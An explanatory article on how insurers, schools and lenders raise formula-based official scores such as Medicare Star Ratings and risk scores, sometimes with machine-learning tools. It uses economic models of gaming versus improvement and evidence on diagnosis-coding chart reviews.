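# Using AI to raise official quality and risk scores: gaming, improvement and the specification of objectives

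## What official scores measure and what depends on them

Governments grade many of the organizations they pay or license, often by formula. In the United States, formulas convert an insurer's records into a rating of one to five stars, a school's test results into a grade from A to F, and a patient's diagnoses into the price the government pays for that patient's insurance. Because the formulas are public, the organizations can study them, and many now use machine learning to raise their scores. For instance, their software predicts which patients are about to stop taking a drug, or searches old medical records for illnesses that nobody reported. A higher score can mean that patients are healthier or children read better, but it can also mean that an insurer or a school has become better at producing the score.

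An *official score* is a rating calculated with a formula that a public body sets or writes into its rules, and it affects the money, permissions or reputation of whoever is rated. The *target outcome* is what the public body wants the score to represent, such as health, learning or loan repayment. Target outcomes are usually slow or expensive to observe, so formulas rely on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in their place. For example, the share of women who had a mammogram in the past two years is a proxy for a reduction in breast cancer deaths, which would take many years to appear and would be hard to attribute to any one insurer.

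### How Medicare's Star Ratings work

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can get coverage directly from the government (traditional Medicare) or from a private insurer (Medicare Advantage). About 34.9 million people, 55% of those eligible, were in private plans in 2025, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly status report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment.

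The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, publishes Star Ratings for these insurers every October. Each rating applies to a contract between CMS and an insurer. A contract typically covers several plans, which may differ in benefits, doctors and region, so the rating shown for a plan partly reflects the other plans under the same contract.

A contract that includes drug coverage faces up to 43 different measures. CMS's *2027 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* lists them all, and counting each one once gives a total weight of 81 points:

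| Type of measure | Number | Weight of each | Share of total weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient experience and complaints | 10 | 2 | 25% | Members' rating of their health plan |
| Process | 19 | 1 | 23% | Women who had a mammogram |
| Intermediate outcome | 5 | 3 | 19% | Patients whose blood pressure is under control |
| Improvement | 2 | 5 | 12% | Change in the contract's own scores since last year |
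| Outcome | 3 | 3 | 11% | Patients who return to hospital soon after discharge |
| Access | 4 | 2 | 10% | Timely decisions on appeals |

CMS's *Medicare 2026 Part C & D Star Ratings Technical Notes* (2025) calls outcome measures "central to assessing quality of care". The 2027 ratings include three outcome measures, which carry about a ninth of the total weight. Their share was smaller in 2026, when two of them, on physical and mental health, had a weight of one each. Most of the rating depends on things that ought to lead to health, such as tests and prescriptions, or on what members think of the service.

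The mammogram measure is an example of how a percentage is converted into stars. The insurer reports the percentage of its female members aged 52 to 74 who had a mammogram in the past two years, leaving out women in hospice care and some other groups. In the 2026 ratings, a contract got one star if it was below 58%, four stars if it reached 76%, and five if it reached 84%. These thresholds between rating levels are called *cut points*. Because of them, a contract gained a star by rising from 75% to 76% but not by rising from 76% to 83%.

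CMS recalculates the cut points every year from the scores of all the contracts. *§ 423.186 Calculation of Star Ratings*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the method for the drug measures. For most measures, a clustering algorithm sorts the scores into five groups so that the scores within each group are as close together as possible (it minimizes the sum of squared distances from the group averages). The boundaries between the groups become the four cut points. CMS first removes extreme outliers, then runs the algorithm ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the contracts each time, and averages the results. For established measures on a percentage scale, a cut point can move by at most five percentage points a year. For patient surveys, CMS instead combines percentile ranks with tests of statistical significance.

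A contract's stars depend partly on its competitors' performance. If other insurers screen more women, an insurer can lose a star because its own rate stays the same or improves more slowly. Pifer Parduhn reported in *Half of Medicare Advantage stars thresholds harder to reach in 2027* (2026) that half of the thresholds had become stricter for the 2027 ratings. The financial effect of threshold changes can be large. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of members in plans that earn a bonus fell from 75% to 68%. KFF, a health-policy research organization, attributes the drop to changes in the thresholds in *Medicare Will Spend More Than $13 Billion on the Medicare Advantage Quality...* (2026).

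The overall rating is a weighted average of the stars on the separate measures. If a contract has *sᵢ* stars on measure *i*, and that measure has weight *wᵢ*, then

overall average = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

For a contract with all 43 measures, one more star for blood pressure adds 3/81, or about 0.04, and one more star for mammograms adds about 0.01. CMS then corrects for the share of members who are poor or disabled, and it ignores the improvement measures if a contract already has four stars and they would lower its rating. It also adds a reward of 0.1 to 0.4 for contracts whose stars are both high and consistent across measures. CMS had planned to replace this reward but kept it for 2027, according to a summary by the Pharmacy Quality Alliance (PQA). Finally, it rounds the result to the nearest half star.

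An insurer near the four-star line has good reason to notice how these steps interact. Four stars nominally require an average of 3.75 before rounding, but in 2026 the smallest reward began at an average of about 3.65. Leaving aside the adjustment for poor and disabled members, a contract at 3.65 with reasonably consistent stars gained 0.1, reached 3.75 and rounded up to four, while a contract at 3.64 gained nothing and rounded down to three and a half. Three extra stars across measures with a weight of three raise the average by slightly more than that 0.1.

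### What four stars are worth

The bonus raises the benchmark, the most that CMS will pay for a member in a given county. The insurer submits a bid, its estimate of what basic coverage will cost. If the bid is below the benchmark, the insurer receives the bid plus a share of the difference, known as the rebate. A rating of four stars or more raises the benchmark for most plans by five percentage points of local spending in traditional Medicare, and by ten in some urban counties.

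Suppose that local spending and the benchmark are both $1,000 a month and the insurer bids $900. At three and a half stars, the insurer keeps 65% of the $100 difference, or $65. At four stars, the benchmark rises to $1,050, and the insurer keeps 65% of $150, or $97.50. The extra half star brings in $32.50 a month, or $390 a year, for each member of average health. The example is invented, but the result is close to the average of $381 that KFF calculates for individual plans in 2026. For a contract with 100,000 members, it comes to $39 million a year. Insurers put most of their rebates into lower charges and extra benefits such as dental care. People in MedPAC's focus groups name those benefits as the main reason for choosing a private plan, so a bonus can also bring in new members.

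KFF estimates national bonus spending at no less than $13.4 billion in 2026, up from $3.0 billion in 2015, while MedPAC puts it at about $16 billion. KFF's calculation assumes that the members of every bonus plan are of average health. But Medicare adjusts its payments for how sick each member appears in the records, and private-plan members have scored as sicker than average every year from 2015 to 2024, so the real bonuses are larger. KFF therefore calls its figure a lower bound and cites MedPAC's estimate, which includes this adjustment. KFF's figure also leaves out any extra cost that arises when insurers raise their bids in response to a higher benchmark. MedPAC's $16 billion is probably the better estimate of the actual cost to taxpayers.

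CMS released the latest results on October 8, 2026. Its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026) reports that 188 of 508 contracts with drug coverage (37%) earned four stars or more. Those contracts hold about 71% of members, because large contracts tend to rate higher. For the year before, CMS's *2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2025) first reported that 40% of contracts, with 64% of members, had earned four stars or more. A lawsuit by the insurer Clover Health led CMS to revise those figures to 44% and 67%. Compared with the revised figures, the share of contracts with four stars or more fell in 2027, while the share of members in them rose.

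One company, Humana, accounts for much of that rise. *Humana soars, Alignment plummets in 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the share of Humana's members in contracts with four or more stars went from 41% to 93% in a single year. Humana covers about a fifth of all Medicare Advantage members, so this jump moved roughly ten percentage points of national enrollment into such contracts, more than the whole national rise. Two years earlier, Humana's ratings had collapsed when one of its largest contracts fell from four and a half stars to three and a half. It is hard to believe that the health of its members, or even the quality of their care, swung that far in both directions. A few very large contracts close to a cut point would be enough to produce this pattern. The published ratings also don't show how an insurer raised its numbers, whether with more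 telephone staff, with software that picks which members to call, or with both.

The 2027 ratings mostly reflect care in 2025 and set the bonuses for 2028, so payment comes long after the care. By then the measures will have begun to change again, because CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) revises the list. MedPAC wants Congress to replace the bonus program, arguing that it adds to spending without giving people much information about the quality of the plans they are choosing between.

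### Risk scores, school grades and credit scores

The Medicare risk score predicts how much one person's care will cost relative to the average, which is set at 1.0. CMS calculates it from age, sex, some other personal details and the diagnoses recorded in the previous year. The insurer's payment rises in proportion to the score. This *risk adjustment* is meant to stop insurers from profiting by avoiding sick people. An insurer receives more for a member with heart failure, for example, because that member will probably cost more. The target outcome is the expected cost of care, and the main proxy is the list of recorded diagnoses. Insurers submit that list, and a fuller list for the same patient means a higher payment.

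Florida has given its public schools letter grades since 1999. An elementary school earns points for the share of its pupils who pass state tests in subjects such as reading and mathematics, for the share who made enough progress since the year before, and for progress among the lowest-scoring quarter. High schools also earn points for graduation rates and college-level courses. The letter depends on the percentage of available points the school earns, with a cutoff for each grade. An F, or two Ds in a row, brings state intervention. An A, or a rise of one letter, can bring the school extra money. The outcome the state wants is learning. The state writes the tests, but the school's own staff hand out and supervise them, and school districts report which pupils were enrolled.

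Private firms build the credit scores that American lenders use. The two main brands are FICO, from Fair Isaac, and VantageScore, which belongs to the three national credit bureaus. No public body writes either formula, and the firms keep the details secret, so a credit score falls outside the strict definition of an official score. But public rules govern its use. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people the right to see and dispute their records, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to consider race or sex and requires them to give reasons for a refusal. A typical score ranks borrowers by the chance that they will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within about two years. Its proxies include past payments, the amount of available credit in use and the age of the accounts. Lenders, not borrowers, send this information to the bureaus, but a borrower can still change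 the record by paying down a card just before the lender reports the balance.

A bank's own default model also estimates whether a borrower will repay, but here the party under scrutiny is the bank. Under the international Basel rules, some large banks can use their own models to estimate the probability of default on their loans, once supervisors have approved the models. The bank puts its estimate into the regulator's formula, which gives the amount of capital the bank must hold against losses. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains from a low estimate. In the Basel formula for home mortgages, cutting the estimated yearly probability of default from 1% to 0.5% reduces the required capital by more than a third, if the estimated loss on each default stays the same.

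In four of these five systems, the rated party supplies at least part of the data, and the bank also builds the model. Only the consumer is rated entirely on data that others report. Regulators do check some of these submissions. Auditors examine the clinical data that insurers submit for the Star Ratings, and CMS cuts a measure to one star if an auditor finds the figure materially biased. For 2027, CMS also began comparing its appeals data with a second set of reports to look for missing cases. But these checks test whether the data are accurate, and an accurate mammogram rate can still reveal little about who survives breast cancer.

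| Score | Who sets the formula | Who supplies the data | What the score decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Star Rating | CMS | Insurers, surveys of members, CMS and its contractors | Bonus payments, size of the rebate, the stars that shoppers see |
| Medicare risk score | CMS | Insurers, from doctors' and hospitals' records; CMS for age and sex | Payment for each member |
| Florida school grade | The state | Pupils' answers on state tests that school staff supervise; school districts | State intervention, extra money, reputation |
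| Consumer credit score | Private firms, with public rules on its use | Lenders, through credit bureaus | Whether a person can borrow, and at what interest rate |
| Bank default model | The bank builds the model; regulators write the capital formula | The bank | How much capital the bank must hold |

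## Telling improvement from gaming

An insurer can report accurate figures and gain a star in its quality rating without making its members any healthier. *Improvement* raises a score by changing the target outcome, while *gaming* raises it without changing that outcome, whether or not it breaks a rule. For example, a clinic improves if better treatment brings more patients' blood pressure under control, but it is gaming the score if staff repeat each reading until they get a low one. Social scientists described this problem decades before anyone used machine learning to raise a score, so the early evidence is all about people and institutions.

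### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a stable statistical pattern tends to "collapse" once officials use it to control something. The usual source for the remark is Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

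In Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that he meant his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. A 1985 comparison of developed economies later provided slightly better evidence. The Reserve Bank of Australia paper *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* reports that the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones in every country. This fits Goodhart's remark, although a difference in behaviour is a much weaker finding than the "collapse" he described.

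The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated Goodhart's idea in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart had described a tendency, but her version allows no exceptions, and some exist. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) cites a car windshield installation company whose output rose after it switched from salaries to pay per windshield. He points out that few jobs are so narrow and easy to check.

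The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a broader law in the 1970s, after studying how governments evaluate social programs. He argued that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it describes. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that a police department solves. Police could corrupt the number by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. They could also raise it by arranging a lighter sentence for a burglar who confessed to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who studied the practice, believed that many of those confessions were false. In that case, the clearance rate had begun to distort criminal justice itself, a kind of damage that Goodhart's law doesn't cover.

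Neither law gives any way to predict how far a particular score will drift, or to decide whether a particular action is gaming.

### A causal definition

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) offers a test for single actions. Strategic classification is the study of prediction rules when the people being scored change their data in response. In the paper's framework, a rule uses a person's features to produce a classification, Ŷ. The person's true label, Y, corresponds to the target outcome. Gaming changes Ŷ but not Y, and improvement changes both.

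Their running example is a software company that prefers job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If skilled programmers simply contribute more, an applicant who contributes to get hired is gaming, because contributing doesn't make her more skilled. But if contributing teaches people to program, the same action is improvement. Past data could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases, so the correlation alone isn't enough to tell gaming from improvement.

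For a rule *f*, Miller and colleagues define the improvement it produces as

I(f) = average Y after people respond to *f* − average Y if they had not responded.

A rule f encourages improvement if I(f), the average change in outcomes when people respond to the rule, is above zero. Otherwise it encourages gaming. This test is lenient, because a rule passes if outcomes rise a little on average, even when gaming accounts for nearly all of the rise in scores. It is also hard to check whether a rule passes, because nobody can observe the same person both responding and not responding.

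Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on symptoms of an outcome, rather than its causes, can still encourage improvement. An employer that pays staff for a low resting heart rate is rewarding a symptom of fitness, but exercise is probably the easiest way to get one. In their mathematical model, a person can change both a cause and a symptom of the outcome, and the score depends only on the symptom. The improvement in the outcome equals −C₁₂, where C₁₂ is the part of the effort that comes from changing the two together. If working on the cause makes the symptom easier to change, C₁₂ is negative and the outcome gets better. If working on one makes the other harder to change, C₁₂ is positive and the outcome gets worse while the score rises.

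A regulator needs to know what causes the outcome and what each action requires of the people it scores. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that rewards improvement is, in general, as hard as discovering the causal relationships among the variables. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, note that distinguishing gaming from improvement in advance takes expert knowledge that is often unavailable. They avoid the problem by assuming that the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same after people respond to the rule. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt it.

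### Fraud, honest error and luck

Fraud involves deliberate falsehood, while gaming depends only on an action's effects, so an action can be one, both or neither. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. That was both fraud and gaming. A school that spends weeks drilling pupils on the format of the questions deceives nobody, but it is gaming if the pupils learn nothing they could use elsewhere. Some cases are harder to classify. In an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors whose pay depended on test gains taught children the answers to specific questions on the final test. The contractors argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal.

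Honest errors, such as a clerk entering the wrong code, can also raise a score without changing the outcome. But nobody makes these errors in order to raise the score, and random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of records. If an organization finds and corrects only the mistakes that lowered its score, the remaining errors no longer cancel out, and the score rises even though every correction is accurate.

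Scores also change through luck. Suppose luck accounts for half of the variation in schools' scores in any one year. A school that scores 10 points below average would then be expected to score only 5 points below it the next year, even if nothing about the school has changed. This *regression to the mean* is not gaming, but it looks like improvement when someone picks out the worst performers and measures them again. Choosing pupils to exploit it is gaming. Campbell had heard rumors that some education programs did this by enrolling only the children with the lowest scores on a first test, so that the rebound would look like a gain.

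### How rewards redirect effort

Economists study gaming as a problem of how people divide their effort. The usual example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Supporters of such pay expect her to work harder, and opponents expect her to drop whatever isn't on the test, such as curiosity or spoken English. In the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom, both things can happen, because a bonus motivates work and also directs attention. If the teacher is indifferent to risk and nobody can measure the untested skills, the best bonus for tested skills is

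B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on tested skills, and B₂ is the value of the same effort on untested ones. The fraction is the amount of untested teaching that each extra unit of tested teaching displaces. The bonus should therefore equal the value of the extra tested teaching minus the value of the untested teaching it displaces. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be larger. If they compete and the untested skills matter enough, the best bonus is zero or negative.

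Related research examines how well a measure matches what the payer wants. Suppose two actions contribute to the real outcome in the proportions (f₁, f₂) and to the measure in the proportions (g₁, g₂). Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow the economist George Baker in using the angle between these two vectors to measure distortion. At zero degrees, the measure rewards each action in proportion to its real value, while at 90 degrees, paying for the measure does not improve the real outcome.

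Gibbons stresses that a high correlation between measure and outcome doesn't guarantee a small angle. A company's earnings and its share price can be highly correlated because both rise in a boom and fall in a recession. But a manager whose bonus depends on earnings may neglect investments that would pay off in ten years. This may be part of what went wrong for the central banks, which had chosen targets because of their past correlations.

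### What happens when software makes gaming cheaper

A small example shows how software fits in. A clinic can raise its blood-pressure score by *a* points through better treatment and by *g* points through repeated readings. The score rises by s = a + g, but the outcome improves only by y = a. The clinic receives a reward of *b* dollars per point, and its costs are a²/(2m) for treatment and g²/(2k) for repeated readings. A higher *m* makes treatment cheaper, and a higher *k* makes gaming cheaper. The clinic therefore maximizes

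b(a + g) − a²/(2m) − g²/(2k).

It adds treatment until one more point costs as much as it earns, which happens when a/m = b, so a = mb. The same reasoning for gaming gives g = kb. The real share of the score gain is therefore a/(a + g) = m/(m + k). The reward *b* cancels, so a bigger bonus increases treatment and gaming in the same proportion.

With a reward of $1 per point, four cases look like this:

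| Case | m | k | Real gain | Gaming | Score gain | Real share | Reward paid per real point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | $2.00 |
| Software makes gaming cheaper | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1/5 | $5.00 |
| Software makes both cheaper | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1/2 | $2.00 |
| Software makes treatment cheaper | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4/5 | $1.25 |

The real share of the gain depends on whether the software reduces the effort of gaming more than the effort of improvement. If it reduces both equally, half of the gain is still gaming, but patients get four times the benefit. A score gain of 5 appears twice in the table, once with one point of real improvement and once with four, so a regulator who sees only the score can't tell these clinics apart.

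When software helps only with gaming, patients are no worse off at first, and the loss falls on whoever pays the bonus. But a sensible payer will then lower the bonus, which harms patients because the clinic improves care less. Suppose each real point is worth $2, and let m and k be the cost parameters for gaming and real improvement. The reward that yields the most value after the clinic's costs is 2m/(m + k) dollars per point. That is $1 without software and 40 cents once gaming costs a quarter as much, and this cut reduces the real gain from 1 point to 0.4.

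The harm is more direct if treatment and gaming need the same nurses. Gibbons notes that cost functions as simple as these leave out competition for attention. Adding a cost of ag/4 accounts for it by making each activity more expensive as the other increases. At $1 a point and without software, the clinic chooses 0.8 points of each, for a score gain of 1.6. When gaming becomes four times cheaper, the clinic chooses 4 points of gaming and no extra treatment, so the score gain more than doubles while the real gain disappears. If the software did the gaming without any help from the nurses, the two activities would no longer compete, and the real gain would return to 1.

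People do useful work without a bonus, so offering one can make the outcome worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his attention to detail, and a job done without care is worth nothing. In their model, any bonus for punctuality makes him stop attending to detail, so the best contract is a fixed fee. According to *Misaligned Agents* (2026), paying more for the poorly measured part of a job doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes the gaming and the misdirected effort worse.

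*A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems* (Klein, 2012) describes work by Omar Al-Ubaydli and three other economists suggesting that pay per piece can motivate people even on tasks that are hard to measure, because workers take the scheme as a sign that the employer is good at monitoring in general. Removing the bonus may not end gaming. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test without one, because good results can still lead to a raise or a better class.

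In the clinic example, every point also earns the same payment, whereas payments under the Star Ratings jump at cut points. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who face a single threshold and can either manipulate their score or improve. Improvement takes more effort but tends to raise the score further. In this model, people just below the threshold tend to manipulate, because a small boost is enough, while some of those further away find improvement worth the effort. If organizations behave the same way, gaming should be most common just below the cut points.

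### Hard cases

Many actions are harder to classify as gaming or improvement than the textbook examples. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of people who want a loan. Changing how they spread their spending across credit cards is gaming, and taking a course in money management can be improvement.

Suppose a measure counts patients as taking their medicine if they collect enough refills to cover 80% of the year, and an insurer signs everyone up for automatic refills. A patient who used to forget to reorder now has her pills and takes them, so the program is an improvement for her. Another patient stopped taking the drug months ago because of side effects, but he still gets the refills. In his case the program is gaming, and possibly harmful, since a doctor who sees the refill record may not realize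 that he stopped. The same program, adopted for the same reason, produced both results. To find out how common each one is, someone would have to check whether patients are taking their pills.

An action can make a score more accurate and still count as gaming under the causal definition. A borrower who pays her credit card in full every month may look more indebted than she is because her lender reports the balance on the statement date, before her payment arrives. If she pays a few days earlier, her score rises but her chance of repaying a loan stays the same, so she is gaming by that definition. Yet her new score may well be more accurate, because the old one treated her ordinary monthly spending as debt.

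A teacher may spend more time on fractions because the state tests them. If her pupils can then use fractions in a shop or a science lesson, they have learned something, whatever her motive. But if she took the extra hours from history, they may have learned less overall. The same lessons can count as improvement if the state's goal is arithmetic, and as gaming, or worse, if its goal is a general education.

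So applying the definition requires someone to decide what the score is for, which opens the definition to a moral objection. Miller and colleagues concede that people usually treat gaming as bad and improvement as good, and usually judge from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite research on how search engine optimization, the practice of adjusting websites to rank higher in search results, comes to seem ethical or unethical. They also cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can give people legitimate control over a rule used to judge them.

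That argument applies well to consumer credit. Borrowers can't see the formula, and a low score can keep them from getting a mortgage. Timing a payment gives them a little influence over the result. The argument is much weaker for a large insurer that collects public money under a published formula.

The causal question remains just as useful. A person can believe that the borrower was entitled to pay early and still agree that she was gaming. Even if her new, higher score was fairer, a lender would be wrong to take it as a sign that she had become more likely to repay.

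## Raising a risk score by recording more diagnoses

A private insurer can raise its income from Medicare by recording more diagnoses for its members, without changing anyone's care. Many of the added diagnoses are true, so the practice is harder to judge than a clinic's habit of repeating a blood-pressure reading until it gets a low one.

The terms "improvement" and "gaming" also don't fit the risk score well. Its target outcome is the expected cost of a member's care, so an insurer that raised the score by changing that outcome would be making its members sicker. Recording more diagnoses does some good if it makes the payment more accurate or leads a doctor to treat a condition that everyone had missed.

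### From diagnosis to payment

A doctor who treats a member puts diagnosis codes on the bill, and the insurer sends them to CMS. CMS sorts the codes into condition categories. Each category that counts for payment has a coefficient that represents how much the condition adds to a person's expected yearly cost. CMS estimates the coefficients from the diagnoses and spending of people in traditional Medicare.

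To score a member, CMS adds up the coefficients for each condition and for age and sex. It divides the sum by a normalization factor, 1.067 in 2026, which keeps the average score at 1.0 in the years after it estimated the coefficients. Then it takes off 5.9%, a cut that Congress requires because private insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does:

risk score = (sum of coefficients ÷ 1.067) × 0.941.

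KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) describes an imaginary Mr. Smith, who is 73 and has diabetes and heart failure. His insurer receives $12,000 a year for a member with a score of 1.0. The insurer then searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity.

| | Original record | With one added diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
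| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | – | 0.186 |
| Sum | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Risk score after both adjustments | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Yearly payment | $10,943 | $12,911 |

(KFF lists 0.336 for heart failure, but its total of 1.034 is correct only if that figure is 0.360.) The added diagnosis raises the annual payment by nearly $2,000, or 18%, whether or not anyone helps Mr. Smith lose weight.

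A higher risk score also helps an insurer attract customers, because CMS multiplies the benchmark by the score, which increases the rebate available for extra benefits. MedPAC illustrates this with three invented plans that cover the same members at the same cost of $900 a month. A plan with three and a half stars and an average risk score of 0.97 gets a monthly rebate of $15 per member. A second plan with the same star rating records modestly more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03 and its rebate to $52. That is slightly more than the $49 that a five-star plan gets with a score of 0.97.

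### How insurers find diagnoses

An insurer can start by looking for missing diagnoses in data it already holds. MedPAC describes insurers searching old claims, past risk scores and drug records for them. If a member collects insulin from the pharmacy but has no diabetes code, the code is probably missing, and a simple rule can catch this. Machine learning can use weaker clues, such as a series of slightly abnormal test results, to estimate how likely each member is to have an unrecorded condition.

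CMS pays for a diagnosis only if it comes from a hospital stay, an outpatient hospital visit or a face-to-face appointment, and only if the medical record supports it. An insurer that suspects a patient has a condition therefore needs to find evidence in the existing notes or get a clinician to see the patient.

A *chart review* is a search of existing medical records for diagnoses that were missing from the original claim. Nurses and medical assistants have traditionally done this work, and they don't have time to read every chart. According to MedPAC, some insurers and vendors appear to use AI to pick the charts most likely to produce revenue. MedPAC cites 2020 material from Optum, a UnitedHealth company, and from Blue Health Intelligence, which analyzes data for Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. Language models can also read free-text notes and show a reviewer a sentence that might support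 a code.

Some insurers send doctors a form listing conditions the insurer suspects a patient has. The doctor confirms the ones that are present and includes them on later claims. The doctor still makes the diagnosis, but the insurer chooses which conditions to ask about. The insurer may pay for each completed form or for each diagnosis code. If it pays for each code, the doctor is paid only for confirming a condition.

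Insurers also send clinicians to members' homes for a *health risk assessment*, a general review of the person's health. Doctors' offices do these assessments too, as part of an annual checkup. An assessment can bring useful care to someone who rarely sees a doctor. But some rely on what patients report, which can put inaccurate or outdated conditions on the record. MedPAC attributes $15 billion of payments in 2023 to diagnoses that appeared only in an assessment, with no treatment for the condition that year. Home visits accounted for $3 billion of that.

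In all these methods, a person can reject a false suggestion: the reviewer who reads the chart, the doctor who gets the form or the clinician who visits the patient's home. An executive must also attest that the insurer's data are accurate. But reviewers can only check the charts they are given, and software that ranks charts by expected revenue will direct them to members who may have an unrecorded illness and away from members whose records contain a false diagnosis. Even if every added diagnosis is true, correcting only the omissions biases the insurer's data upward.

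### More additions than removals

The available figures show that chart reviews add diagnoses far more often than they remove them. KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* (2025) examines a 20% sample of the records that insurers submitted to CMS for 2022. For 17% of members, chart reviews added a diagnosis that raised the risk score and appeared nowhere else in the year's records. They removed a condition that counted toward the score for just over 1%. MedPAC estimates that these additions were worth $24 billion in 2023, about 6% of all payments to private plans.

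| Insurer | Members with a chart review | Members with a paying diagnosis added | Members with one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVS Health | 86% | 19% | Under 1% |
| Elevance | 82% | 19% | Under 1% |
| UnitedHealth | 77% | 23% | Under 1% |
| Centene | 73% | 26% | Under 1% |
| Humana | 34% | 9% | Under 1% |
| Kaiser Permanente | 27% | 4% | Just under 4% |
| All insurers | 62% | 17% | Just over 1% |

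Additions should somewhat outnumber removals if doctors forget codes more often than they invent them. MedPAC lists several innocent reasons why a diagnosis might be missing. The doctor may have left it off the claim, the insurer may never have sent CMS a record of the visit, or the patient may have had more diagnoses than the form had spaces. KFF's count also misses removals in which an insurer replaced an entire record. Kaiser's additions and removals are roughly equal, but Kaiser largely runs its own hospitals and medical groups, so its original records may be more complete than other insurers'.

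The year's records also show no care for the added diagnoses. KFF didn't check prescriptions, so some of these patients may have been taking medicine for the condition, though a doctor who prescribes a drug normally records the reason at the same visit. KFF's figures don't separate the work of software from the work of people. The $24 billion is the value of all chart reviews, and nobody knows how much smaller it would have been without AI.

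The Justice Department has sued several insurers, alleging that they used chart reviews to add diagnoses while leaving invalid ones in place. Kaiser agreed to pay $556 million to resolve the department's allegations of fraudulent coding, according to Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*. The settlement doesn't establish that Kaiser committed fraud, because no court decided whether the allegations were true. Kaiser's low figures in the table don't rule out fraud either, because they cover only chart reviews and an insurer can add diagnoses in other ways.

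UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, has faced similar accusations. In January 2026, the majority staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee published a report on UnitedHealth's diagnosis coding. Trilliant Health, a health-data company, says the report gives many examples of software used to "manufacture" more serious diagnoses.

In its own defense, UnitedHealth has since published results from an outside review of its home visits. By the company's account, the review found that medical records supported almost 97% of the diagnoses (Parduhn, 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). Two months later, federal auditors concluded that one UnitedHealth plan and one Humana plan had together received almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans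 of upcoding*). *Upcoding* means reporting a more serious or more expensive code than the facts justify.

Both results could be right, since they cover different sets of diagnoses. But this kind of review checks only whether the medical record supports a code, and a supported code can still lead to the wrong payment.

### When every added diagnosis is true

Insurers say that they are correcting years of under-recording, and they are right that the records are incomplete. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for the procedures they perform, so a doctor has little reason to list every condition a patient has. But CMS uses those incomplete lists to set its prices.

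Suppose 100 people are in traditional Medicare and 20 of them have kidney disease. A healthy person costs $8,000 a year and a person with kidney disease costs $11,000, so the total is $860,000. Doctors record the disease in only 10 of the 20 patients. In CMS's data, the 10 people with a kidney code cost $11,000 each. The 90 people without one cost $8,333 on average, because they include the 10 unrecorded patients. CMS therefore sets its prices at $8,333 for anyone, plus $2,667 for a kidney code.

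A private insurer now enrolls 100 people with exactly the same health and the same costs, and it records all 20 cases. CMS pays

80 × $8,333 + 20 × $11,000 = about $886,700.

That is about $26,700, or 3%, more than the care costs, even though every diagnosis is true. The basic price already included a share of the cost of unrecorded kidney disease, so Medicare has paid for those 10 patients twice. The overpayment is larger if doctors mostly leave mild cases unrecorded. If the 10 unrecorded patients cost only $1,000 more than a healthy person, Medicare overpays by about $28,900, even though the group's care costs less.

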